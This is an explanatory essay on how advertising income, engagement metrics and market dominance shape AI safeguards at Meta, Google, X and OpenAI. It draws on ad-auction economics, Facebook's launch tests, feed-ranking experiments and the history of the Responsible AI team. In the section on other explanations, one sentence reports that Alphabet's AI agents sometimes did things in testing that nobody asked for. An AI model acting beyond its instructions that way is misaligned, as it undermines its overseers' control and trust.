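# How advertising revenue and market dominance weaken ethical safeguards in AI

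## How advertising and market share pay for AI products

Many of the most widely used artificial intelligence (AI) systems are free to use. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI models to choose the posts and ads that each person sees. Google uses them to rank search results, and OpenAI lets most people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, for free. At Meta and Google, it is mostly advertisers who pay for the computers and staff. OpenAI earns its money chiefly from subscribers and business customers, though advertising has become a growing part of its income in 2026.

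Critics have long argued that this arrangement gives companies a reason to keep their safeguards weak. A safeguard is any rule, design choice or enforcement step that reduces harm from an AI system, such as a ban on ads for counterfeit medicine, a change to a feed that reduces the spread of false rumours, or a team that checks who is buying ads. A published list of ethical principles counts only if it changes what the system or the staff do. Many safeguards cost a company nothing on balance, and some earn money, as a spam filter does by making an email service more attractive. The dispute is about safeguards that leave the company with fewer users, less use or fewer ads to sell.

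### Two groups of customers

Economists call a business like Google a two-sided market because it serves two groups that each value the other's presence. Newspapers, which serve readers and advertisers, are an older example. The French economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, who set out much of the theory in 2003, showed that such a business has to decide both how much to charge in total and how to divide that charge between the two groups. Advertisers want users far more than users want advertisers, so the business often charges users nothing.

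When a product is free, users who dislike it can't respond by ending their payments, as they could with a paid product. They can only use it less, so the company notices a harm mainly when it drives people away. The company can't detect a harm this way if it comes from something that keeps people using the product.

Advertisers buy the chance that a certain kind of person will notice an ad and act on it, which is often described more loosely as attention. Meta reports its sales in impressions (single showings of an ad), while Google reports clicks for its search ads. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, quotes the definitions that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives US regulators. Paid clicks "represent engagement by users", and the cost per click is the average charge for each such engagement. More generally, engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies,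 time spent or days active.

Revenue is then the number of engagements or impressions multiplied by the price of each. In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks on Google's own sites and apps rose 8% from a year earlier and the price per click rose 4%. Multiplying 1.08 by 1.04 gives growth of about 12%. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the same figure for growth in search revenue that quarter. Time spent matters more to Meta than to Google, because a feed has room for more ads the longer a person scrolls, while a search engine can profit from a short visit that ends in a click on an insurance ad.

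A large user base matters because of network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. WhatsApp, for example, is useful because one's friends have it. In a two-sided market, more users also attract more advertisers, whose money pays for features that attract more users. Chatbots have a weaker network effect, since nobody needs their friends to use ChatGPT. Their makers still chase market share, partly because an advertising business will later need a large audience and partly because conversations supply data for improving the models. Xinhua reported that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in October 2026 that the company's Gemini chatbot app had reached 1 billion users.

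The effect on safety depends on how secure the company's market position is. A company still competing for users has reason to avoid any safeguard that makes its product less pleasant than a rival's. A company with market dominance can make its product worse without losing many users. In 2024, for example, a US court found that Google held a monopoly in search. A dominant company risks less by adding safeguards, but it also loses little by leaving a harm in place.

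### How the ad auction works

Companies sell most online ads by automated auction, just before the page loads. Suppose someone searches for running shoes. Advertisers have already told the search engine the most they will pay for a click on that search. The search engine uses a model to predict how likely this person is to click on each ad, multiplies each bid by that probability, and ranks the ads by the result. In the classic auction, the winner pays the smallest amount that would have kept it in first place. Real auctions also consider other factors, such as the quality of the ad.

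In an invented example, Shop A bids $2.00 a click and has a 5% chance of a click, so its score is $0.10 per showing. Shop B bids $3.00 but has only a 2% chance, so its score is $0.06. Shop C scores $0.04. Shop A wins although it bid less than Shop B, and it pays $1.20 a click because $1.20 times 5% equals Shop B's score.

The better the search engine predicts clicks, the more it can earn from the same page, so it has a reason to collect data about users and build better AI. Enforcing rules against dishonest advertisers, however, can reduce its income. Suppose Shop B sells counterfeit shoes and the search engine bans it. A would have won the top slot either way, but now it has to beat only C, so its price falls to $0.80 a click and the search engine's expected income from the slot drops by a third. Dishonest bidders can therefore be worth money to a platform even when they lose, because they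 push up what honest ones pay.

Chatbots complicate the sale, since a conversation has no fixed keywords and its subject drifts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose one solution. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In their scheme the chatbot first writes its answer with no ads in it. Advertisers have bid in advance on broad "genres" such as hotels or airlines. For each gap between two passages of the answer, the platform estimates the probability that each genre fits the surrounding text. An advertiser's value for the gap is then roughly

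value ≈ sum over genres of (bid for the genre × probability that the genre fits)

In another invented example, an airline bids $1.00 on the airline genre and $0.20 on the hotel genre. If a paragraph about getting to New York is 70% likely to suit the first and 10% likely to suit the second, the gap is worth $0.72 to the airline. The platform inserts the winning ad unaltered and labels it. Speed does not seem to be much of an obstacle, since the auction took about 1.25 seconds on an ordinary laptop in a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps.

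The design has several safeguards: staff can screen the ads beforehand, the advertiser never sees the user's conversation, and the ad cannot blend into the answer. These safeguards come from the rules around the auction, not from its prices. Xu and colleagues use a well-known pricing rule, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG), which charges each winner for the value the other bidders lose because it takes part. Their auction tries to maximise "social welfare", which they define as the combined gains of the advertisers and the platform, leaving out users and everyone else.

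Economists use the term externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter its price. When a company sells an ad to a swindler, the price reflects what the swindler expects to earn but not the savings the victim loses. Users deal with the platform every day but take no part in the sale of the ad. They can leave the platform, but other people who are harmed may never have used it, such as relatives who support a defrauded pensioner or voters in a town where a false rumour spreads.

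### How much of the money comes from advertising

Meta gets almost all of its revenue from advertising. In the second quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $59.4 billion of the company's $60.8 billion in revenue, or about 98% (Meta, 2026). The share was the same in the third quarter, at $63.06 billion of $64.60 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

Alphabet depends less on advertising, and its dependence is falling. The company reported in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* that online advertising brought in more than 70% of its 2025 revenue. Its detailed accounts show $294.7 billion out of $402.8 billion, or 73%, down from 77% in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 the share was about 64% ($82.0 billion of $127.6 billion), according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Advertising revenue still grew 11% over the year, but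 the share fell because revenue from cloud computing, which Google sells to businesses, doubled to $30.7 billion.

OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from an executive's remarks and press reports, not a securities filing. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT's ads were earning at a rate of $3 billion a year after a spike on Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the company's total revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, which would make advertising about 4% to 6% of revenue. The share is a little higher if calculated from the $10 billion of third-quarter revenue reported in The Information's *OpenAI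 Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

Advertising brings in such a small part of OpenAI's revenue that anyone who blames it for a weakness in ChatGPT has to explain how it could have had that effect. Part of the explanation may be the income OpenAI expects from ads in the future. Xu and colleagues cite more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million paying consumers, so roughly one user in eighteen pays. Answering the rest uses computing power, and advertising is the obvious way to earn money from them. OpenAI also has reason to look for new income, because its total revenue had not grown for two months and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. But a company without ads would still want to keep its nonpaying users in the hope that they subscribe later, so the pursuit of market share can create much the same incentive as advertising.

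Meta's advertising also pays for building its AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $31.1 billion on data centres and other capital goods, more than half its advertising revenue. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after that spending, was only $784 million, compared with $8.5 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative. Meta can borrow, and its long-term debt grew by $25 billion in the first half of the year. Still, a company in this position is less able than before to accept a safeguard that lowers revenue.

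### When a safeguard pays for itself

A company that cares only about profit will adopt a safeguard if

expected penalties avoided + losses of users and advertisers avoided > revenue lost + running cost

In this condition, the harm that the safeguard prevents counts only to the extent that it would cost the company money, through courts, regulators, or lost customers. The following example uses invented round numbers, which could be millions of dollars a year.

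| Effect of adopting the safeguard | Amount | Counts in the company's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | −40 | Yes |
| Running cost | −10 | Yes |
| Expected penalties avoided | +15 | Yes |
| Losses of users and advertisers avoided | +5 | Yes |
| Harm to others avoided | +120 | No |

By adopting the safeguard, the company gains 20 and gives up 50, so it loses 30 and has a good financial reason to reject it. Penalties only move money from the company to the government, so the social calculation leaves them out. If the lost revenue counts as a real loss, the safeguard has benefits of 125 and costs of 50, a net gain to society of 75.

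Several changes would each reverse the decision. The expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, could rise from 15 to more than 45. If the 15 stands for a 10% chance of a fine of 150, the government could reach the break-even point by tripling either the chance or the fine. Users and advertisers could also become more willing to leave, so that the company saves more than 35 by keeping them. Finally, if the revenue came from subscribers and the safeguard reduced that revenue by less than 10, the company would adopt the safeguard without outside pressure.

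The revenue lost to a safeguard has to be measured, because scarcer ads can fetch higher prices. One per cent of Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $590 million, but a safeguard that removed 1% of its ads could cost less than that. Rijo notes that on the outside websites and apps where Google places ads, impressions fell 14% in the third quarter while the price of each rose 14%, which works out to a fall in revenue of only about 2%. This was not an experiment, and part of the price rise may reflect a shift from websites to apps, but it shows that revenue need not fall as fast as the number of ads.

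Penalties are harder to judge. Meta recorded $2.4 billion of legal charges in the second quarter, an amount its advertising business takes in within four days. Meta did not say in its results which cases the charges covered, so some may not concern missing safeguards. The company also warned investors that trials over harm to young people might end in "a material loss". A manager considering a safeguard today has to weigh an uncertain verdict some years away against revenue the company would lose this quarter, and will probably give the verdict too little weight.

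An advertising business also has some commercial reasons to behave well, because it can lose users and advertisers. Alphabet told investors in a filing that users may lose confidence in its brands if it responds badly to misinformation or to objectionable practices by advertisers, and that many advertisers can end their contracts at any time. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Alphabet expects to lose.

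The condition also does not account for conscience. Executives and engineers sometimes accept a loss because they think it is right, and a founder who controls the votes can make the whole company accept it. The condition predicts only that, across many decisions, safeguards that pay for themselves will survive more often than those that do not.

### Where the argument comes from

In 1998, two years before Google began selling search ads, its founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page were graduate students at Stanford. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their paper describing Google, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They gave the example of a search for "cellular phone", for which their prototype's top result was a study of how phones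 distract drivers. They thought a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They worried most about small biases, which outsiders would find very hard to detect, and for that reason they wanted a search engine to exist in the academic world.

Brin and Page were concerned with advertisers' influence on results. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, focused on data in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). By her account, Google came under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash and discovered that data left over from people's searches could predict which ads they would click. She calls this data "behavioral surplus". Companies then competed to gather more of it, and in time to steer people's behaviour to make it easier to predict. Cory Doctorow, a writer and activist, objected in *How to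 Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the advertising industry's boasts about its persuasive power too seriously. He puts more of the blame on monopoly. The disagreement matters in practice because banning targeted ads and breaking up companies address different causes, and a remedy for one would do little about the other.

In 2021 the Pew Research Center and Elon University published a canvass of technologists, researchers, business leaders and activists. It asked whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused mainly on the public good by 2030. Of the 602 who answered, 68% expected they would not, and many of these pointed to the profit motive of the companies that build AI. The canvass was not a random sample and was published two years before ChatGPT became widely used, so it is evidence of informed opinion rather than of companies' behaviour.

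### Other explanations for weak safeguards

Respondents to that canvass also gave reasons that compete with the financial explanation. One is that the technical problem is hard. According to Rijo, Alphabet disclosed in October 2026 that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked for. Advertisers don't gain from this behavior, and it is hard to see how a different business model would have prevented it.

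People also disagree about what an ethical system would do. Some may consider a claim misinformation while others consider it political opinion, and a company that removes it will anger somebody. Governments disagree as well. Alphabet complains in its annual report that different countries' laws on the same topic sometimes seem to conflict. A third explanation is competition between states, above all the United States and China. A government that fears falling behind may hesitate to impose rules, and companies can cite the same fear when they argue against regulation.

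These explanations can all be true at once, and one can make another worse. For example, a safety problem stays hard for longer if nobody pays people to work on it. But each explanation would lead us to expect different evidence. If technical difficulty is to blame, safeguards should be weak where no working method exists. If the cause is money, some companies should have dropped or weakened a method that worked in their own tests because usage or revenue fell. If the cause is disagreement over values, rules should be weak on political speech but not on fraud, which hardly anyone defends. Rivalry with China might explain haste in building the most powerful models, but it doesn't explain well why a company would decide to keep running a suspicious ad.

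## How engagement targets decide which systems are launched

Facebook is the best place to look for a case where a company dropped a working safeguard because usage fell. Its former employees have described how it decided what to launch.

### The test before a launch

For *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), Karen Hao, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, interviewed current and former Facebook staff, many of them anonymously. Her account of the launch process relies on Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018.

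A team begins by training a model on Facebook's internal platform, FBLearner Flow. The model might reorder posts or catch those that break the company's rules. The team then tries it on a small share of users in an A/B test, an experiment that gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. The team measures how the model changes likes, comments and shares. If engagement falls too much (Hao gives no threshold), the team discards the model. Otherwise it launches the model and continues to monitor engagement. Every few days, Gade's engineers got a notification that likes or comments were down, and they had to find the cause and decide whether any model needed retraining.

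One measure of engagement was L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. Someone who opens the app for a minute on six days counts towards it, but someone who uses it for three hours only on Saturdays does not, so L6/7 measures habit more than time. Suppose a team tries a new model on one million people and compares them with another million. In the comparison group, 60.0% meet the L6/7 standard, compared with 59.7% in the test group. With groups this large, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 0.14 percentage points, so the team can be fairly sure that the model reduced the number of regular users. Among a billion users, the same drop would mean three million fewer regular users. The comparison does not measure how many people the model protected from a threat or a false rumour.

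Models that enforce the rules went through the same test as models that rank posts, which is a problem for safeguards. In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a chart showing that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the company's rules. A model that demotes such posts will therefore tend to do badly in the test, and a more accurate model may do worse. Zuckerberg proposed to demote these "borderline" posts anyway, so he was willing, at least in principle, to give up some engagement. Hao doubts that demotion can keep up, because a model needs thousands of examples to recognise a new kind of falsehood, and in the meantime the ranking models go on promoting whatever gets through.

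Facebook also turned down changes that its own staff expected to reduce engagement. In 2016 a company researcher, Monica Lee, found that Facebook's recommendations led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. The next year Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force to find out whether maximizing engagement was adding to political polarization. The task force found a correlation and concluded that reducing polarization would mean accepting lower engagement. By mid-2018 it had proposed several fixes, such as recommending a wider range of groups, and had conceded that some of them were "antigrowth". Facebook did not adopt most of the proposals, and the task force disbanded.

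Hao draws here on internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reviewed, and Facebook disputed the newspaper's account. A correlation does not show that engagement ranking caused the polarization, so executives may have had honest doubts. Politics also affected decisions. According to the Journal, Facebook's policy staff shelved one change to the recommendation models in 2018, arguing that it would be unfair to conservatives.

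### How a change of weights reorders a feed

To decide which posts come first, a platform gives each one a score. In engagement-based ranking, the score depends on a model's predictions of how much each user will interact with the post. A simplified formula is

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (comment weight × chance of a comment) + (share weight × chance of a share)

Real formulas have more terms. Milli, Carroll and colleagues note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that Twitter (now X) was predicting ten types of engagement in April 2023, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. A model makes these predictions, but people at the company choose how to weight them.

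The numbers in this example are invented. A like counts 1 under both the old and new weights, while a comment goes from 2 to 10 and a share from 2 to 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score, old weights | Score, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| An attack on a politician | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.23 | 0.80 |

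The new weights reverse the old order and put the attack above the photo, although neither the posts nor the predictions have changed. If the company raised only the comment weight, the order would flip once a comment counted for more than 2.75 likes. This can happen without anyone deciding to promote political attacks, because the formula counts a furious comment the same as a kind one.

Facebook made such a change in January 2018, announcing in a post titled "Bringing People Closer Together" that it would give more weight to "meaningful social interactions", such as comments among friends. The company argued that people feel better after talking with friends than after passively watching videos, and it accepted that people would use Facebook somewhat less. Zuckerberg told investors that month that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook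 by roughly 50 million hours a day. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, Facebook now gave one point for a like, five for a reaction such as "love" or "angry", and 30 for a substantial comment.

People also comment on things they hate. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about the opposing political side drew especially many comments and reactions, above all "angry" reactions. It concluded that the 2018 change may have helped to spread hostile posts. That conclusion is inferred from which posts were popular, because nobody outside the company could test Facebook's old and new weights side by side.

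The Journal also reported that Facebook's data scientists had warned of the same effect and proposed fixes. In April 2020, according to one employee's note of a meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing one fix more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Yet a fix could reduce engagement less than managers feared. The Washington Post reported that after Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and were just as active.

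### What staff learn to work on

A launch test also affects which projects employees start. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores have reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

In a simple version of the model, an employee divides effort between a task with measurable results and a task without them. Effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and

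pay = salary + (bonus rate × measured result)

Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. An employee with two tasks and no bonus has no reason to prefer either, and will split the time as the employer asks. If there is any bonus for the task the employer can measure, the employee can earn more by moving time to it without working any harder, so all the effort goes there. For example, if a company pays a bonus of $10 for each hour of work that raises engagement, an engineer whose manager wants 15 hours a week spent reducing harmful posts gives up $150 a week by complying. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do best to pay a flat salary, even if it could measure one of them perfectly.

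Hao's interviews fit this pattern. Facebook employees' reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop those that met resistance from above. Pay incentives were also linked to engagement and growth. One former researcher told her that his team had found that users who engaged with melancholy posts could end up seeing more and more negative material. The team proposed that the ranking models stop optimising only for engagement for these users, but leaders hesitated. They did push a project to predict when someone was about to livestream a suicide, which needed no change to the ranking and had a negligible effect on engagement. The researcher thought it had little chance of working. A Facebook spokesperson could find no record of the proposal about melancholy posts, and the company said the suicide project had led to more checks on people at risk.

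This evidence is testimony, much of it from one anonymous person, and employees in any company drop projects that their bosses dislike. The theory also fits imperfectly in two ways. The former researcher said that his team had measured polarization in "study after study", so staff could sometimes measure the harm, but the result did not count towards anyone's review. Holmström and Milgrom also assume an employer who wants both tasks done and loses money if either is neglected, whereas a bonus for engagement alone may suit a company well when the harm falls mostly on outsiders.

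Holmström and Milgrom suggested putting hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. Facebook did something similar when it set up its Responsible AI team, but such a team can achieve little if its proposals still have to pass an engagement test.

### Does engagement ranking promote divisive posts?

The evidence that engagement ranking shows people more divisive posts is better than the evidence that it changes what they believe. Critics of engagement ranking often conflate the two claims.

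In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

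The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD) than the comparison tweets. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The comparison tweets came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so the choice of accounts can't explain the gap.

The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see the tweets. Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. So a company that chooses a feed by time spent will choose the one whose political tweets users say they want less.

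Ranking tweets by what users say they want is not a complete remedy either. When Milli and colleagues did this, anger and partisanship fell, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and each person's pool held only about twenty tweets.

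Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also found large differences in content between ranked and chronological feeds. They collected the first 100 posts that participants would see under X's ranking and in reverse chronological order. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the ranked feed, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. But X's owner may have political aims, so engagement may not explain all of these differences.

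The results for Facebook are more mixed. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed around the 2020 US election. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content, as critics of ranking would expect, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The increase in untrustworthy content suggests that Facebook's ranking had been limiting users' exposure to some misinformation.

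That last finding led to a dispute. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a different Meta dataset, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% in that period. Guess and colleagues had reported that this share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Reversing the 24% fall shrinks that gap to about 22%, but this is only a rough estimate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't quite match.

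Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they did not report the emergency changes. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, said Facebook had announced the changes but the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but it had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to University College Dublin.

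Even on the critics' reading, Facebook reduced misinformation for a few months by changing its ranking. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees claimed that the company withdrew these emergency measures for the sake of growth. If they are right, Facebook chose growth over a safeguard that worked.

### What a less toxic feed costs the company

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) ran much the same test as a platform would, but without the platforms' help, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people did. Then, for six weeks, it hid from a randomly chosen group any post or comment that a model predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. This removed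 7% of the posts and comments the group would have seen.

People in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, about 9% less. They saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. At 2022 ad prices, the researchers estimated the lost revenue at about $440 across all users, or roughly 60 cents each. That is a small sum, but the same proportional loss would be significant for a platform with billions of users unless scarcer ads sold for much more.

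Participants spent some of the lost time on rival platforms. They used other sites for 1.8 more minutes a day, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. The average toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Other users benefit from this, but the platform gains only if those users respond by using the site more.

Lower engagement does not necessarily leave users worse off, because people can be drawn to the comments under posts they dislike. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Some evidence also suggested that people wanted extra pay to read hateful posts, though not to read merely profane ones.

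Later work casts doubt on whether hiding such posts is good for readers. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week trial with 664 people that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding them raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD, while hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen material had no such effect. It also made participants lonelier, perhaps because many of the hidden posts showed what their friends and political allies were arguing about. Hiding abuse may still protect the people it targets. But even a company that ignored engagement and tested this safeguard on its readers' mental health might have rejected it.

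Moving posts down the feed seems to reduce engagement less than hiding them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used an extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For some of them, the extension moved down posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. In a preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the effects on use were too small to distinguish from chance. People whose feeds had these posts moved down liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a slight fall in time spent and likes in the published version.

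The preprint suggests one reason why the loss was so small. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If this holds elsewhere, a platform could demote hostile posts and keep most of its political audience. In an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network, a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable (Northwestern University, 2026). However, a company that sells ads has more reason to measure time spent on the platform than enjoyment.

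### Does the feed change what people believe?

Guess and colleagues found that people who moved to a chronological feed used Facebook and Instagram much less, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. The dispute over the emergency measures weakens this result somewhat, since the ranked feed in the comparison was tamer than usual, but it is not evidence that ranking polarizes people.

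Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for the null result. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. Switching it on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not shift opinions back.

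The likely reason is that people exposed to the ranked feed had begun to follow conservative activists, whose posts keep appearing in a chronological feed. If Facebook's ranking had worked similarly, its effects could have been in place before the 2020 experiment began. However, only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

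Neither switch changed affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters). But in the preprint by Piccardi and colleagues, pushing hostile posts down made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding hostile posts made them feel 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. However, the margin of error for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the treatment lasted only a week, during an election campaign. It was also much more targeted than a change of feed, removing about 91% of people's exposure to hostile posts.

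Hostile posts can make people somewhat more hostile, at least for a while, and X's ranking shifted some political opinions, but nobody has shown that engagement ranking itself drives the long rise in polarization. The experiments may also miss its largest effects. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking rewards people for writing certain kinds of posts, which over the years may change what everyone writes, including the posts in a chronological feed. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers doesn't change writers' incentives.

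A company's own A/B tests have the same limitation. If Facebook had run the 2020 experiment as an ordinary launch test, it would have found that the chronological feed greatly reduced use and did not improve political attitudes.

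## How revenue decides which harms get attention

A launch test can block a safeguard only after someone has built it, and managers decide earlier which harms anyone will work on. Critics of the large platforms claim that a harm gets staff and money when fixing it would ward off regulation, bad press or advertiser complaints, and would reduce engagement only slightly. In their view, the severity of a harm matters mainly because of the pressure it puts on the company.

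This is a rough version of the profit condition given earlier. Pressure stands for the penalties and lost customers a company avoids by making a fix, and engagement stands for the revenue it gives up. A company may therefore accept an expensive fix if the pressure is strong enough. The claim is about what a company funds, so it can be true even if everyone on the safety staff is sincere.

### Facebook's Responsible AI team

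In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Few people knew those algorithms better than Quiñonero, who had built models that predict who will click on which ad and then led the group that spread machine learning through the rest of the company. Most of what outsiders know about the team comes from Hao.

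The team began in April 2018 with five people and could work on anything it liked involving AI and society. One early idea was to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to see them. Members hoped that the team would eventually have the power to stop projects that broke its guidelines. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and many of the team's ideas remained theoretical. A team of five would probably have achieved little in its first few months at any company, so this period is weak evidence by itself.

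In late August, President Donald Trump accused Facebook, Google and Twitter of suppressing conservatives, and the hashtag #StopTheBias spread quickly. On September 20, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team started. He wanted to know what Quiñonero had learned about AI bias, a model's tendency to treat some groups worse than others, and how to remove it from the models that moderate content. After the meeting, bias was the team's top priority, and Quiñonero had more money and staff.

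Hao told Hickey in *Numlock Sunday* that there were two reasons for the choice. Facebook was in legal trouble over housing ads, and it wanted to be able to tell a Republican government that its moderation was not biased against conservatives. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had filed a complaint about the ads that August, and it brought formal charges the following March. Hao said she did not know whether Zuckerberg and Quiñonero had explicitly discussed the #StopTheBias campaign, so that part of her explanation depends on the timing. Facebook denied that it took up bias to protect its growth or to get ahead of regulation, and a spokesperson said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". Schroepfer did expect Congress to pass laws on algorithmic discrimination soon, but he may also have agreed with such laws.

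Facebook never gave the team a mandate to work on the recommendation systems that can spread misinformation, even after merging it with a privacy team in 2020 to form Responsible AI. Hao found no team with that mandate in the company's list of its other safety projects. A spokesperson replied that Facebook divided the work among the teams that knew each part of the platform. That is a sensible arrangement, but Schroepfer had told Hao that an important and poorly defined problem needs a dedicated team. Quiñonero said his team could not feasibly study everything.

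### When fairness blocks a safeguard

Facebook's policy staff, who worked separately from Quiñonero's team, cited fairness to stop some other safeguards. In an invented example, conservatives and liberals each post 1,000 items about vaccines, and 100 of the conservative posts and 50 of the liberal ones are false. A detector that catches 80% of the false posts in each group and flags no true ones would flag 80 conservative posts and 40 liberal ones.

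Under the Responsible AI team's later guidelines, this detector is fair because it treats a false post the same way whoever wrote it. The policy staff thought a fair model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. To meet that standard without flagging true posts by liberals, the detector would have to let through another 40 false posts by conservatives.

A former researcher told Hao that policy staff had blocked a real detector on these grounds after it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. He said a version altered to meet their demand would have had no effect on misinformation. A spokesperson for the policy team said that similar cases reported in newspapers were isolated and mischaracterised, but declined to comment on the record about the detectors. Hao does not report that this detector reduced engagement, so fear of a political fight explains the decision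 better than a direct loss of engagement does. Hao would answer that Facebook feared the fight because regulation and the loss of conservative users would slow its growth.

### Two projects for people in distress

The suicide-detection project and the proposal on melancholy posts were both meant to help people at risk, and both came up at the same company within a few years. Leaders pushed the suicide project but hesitated over the proposal, which would have changed what the ranking models optimised for.

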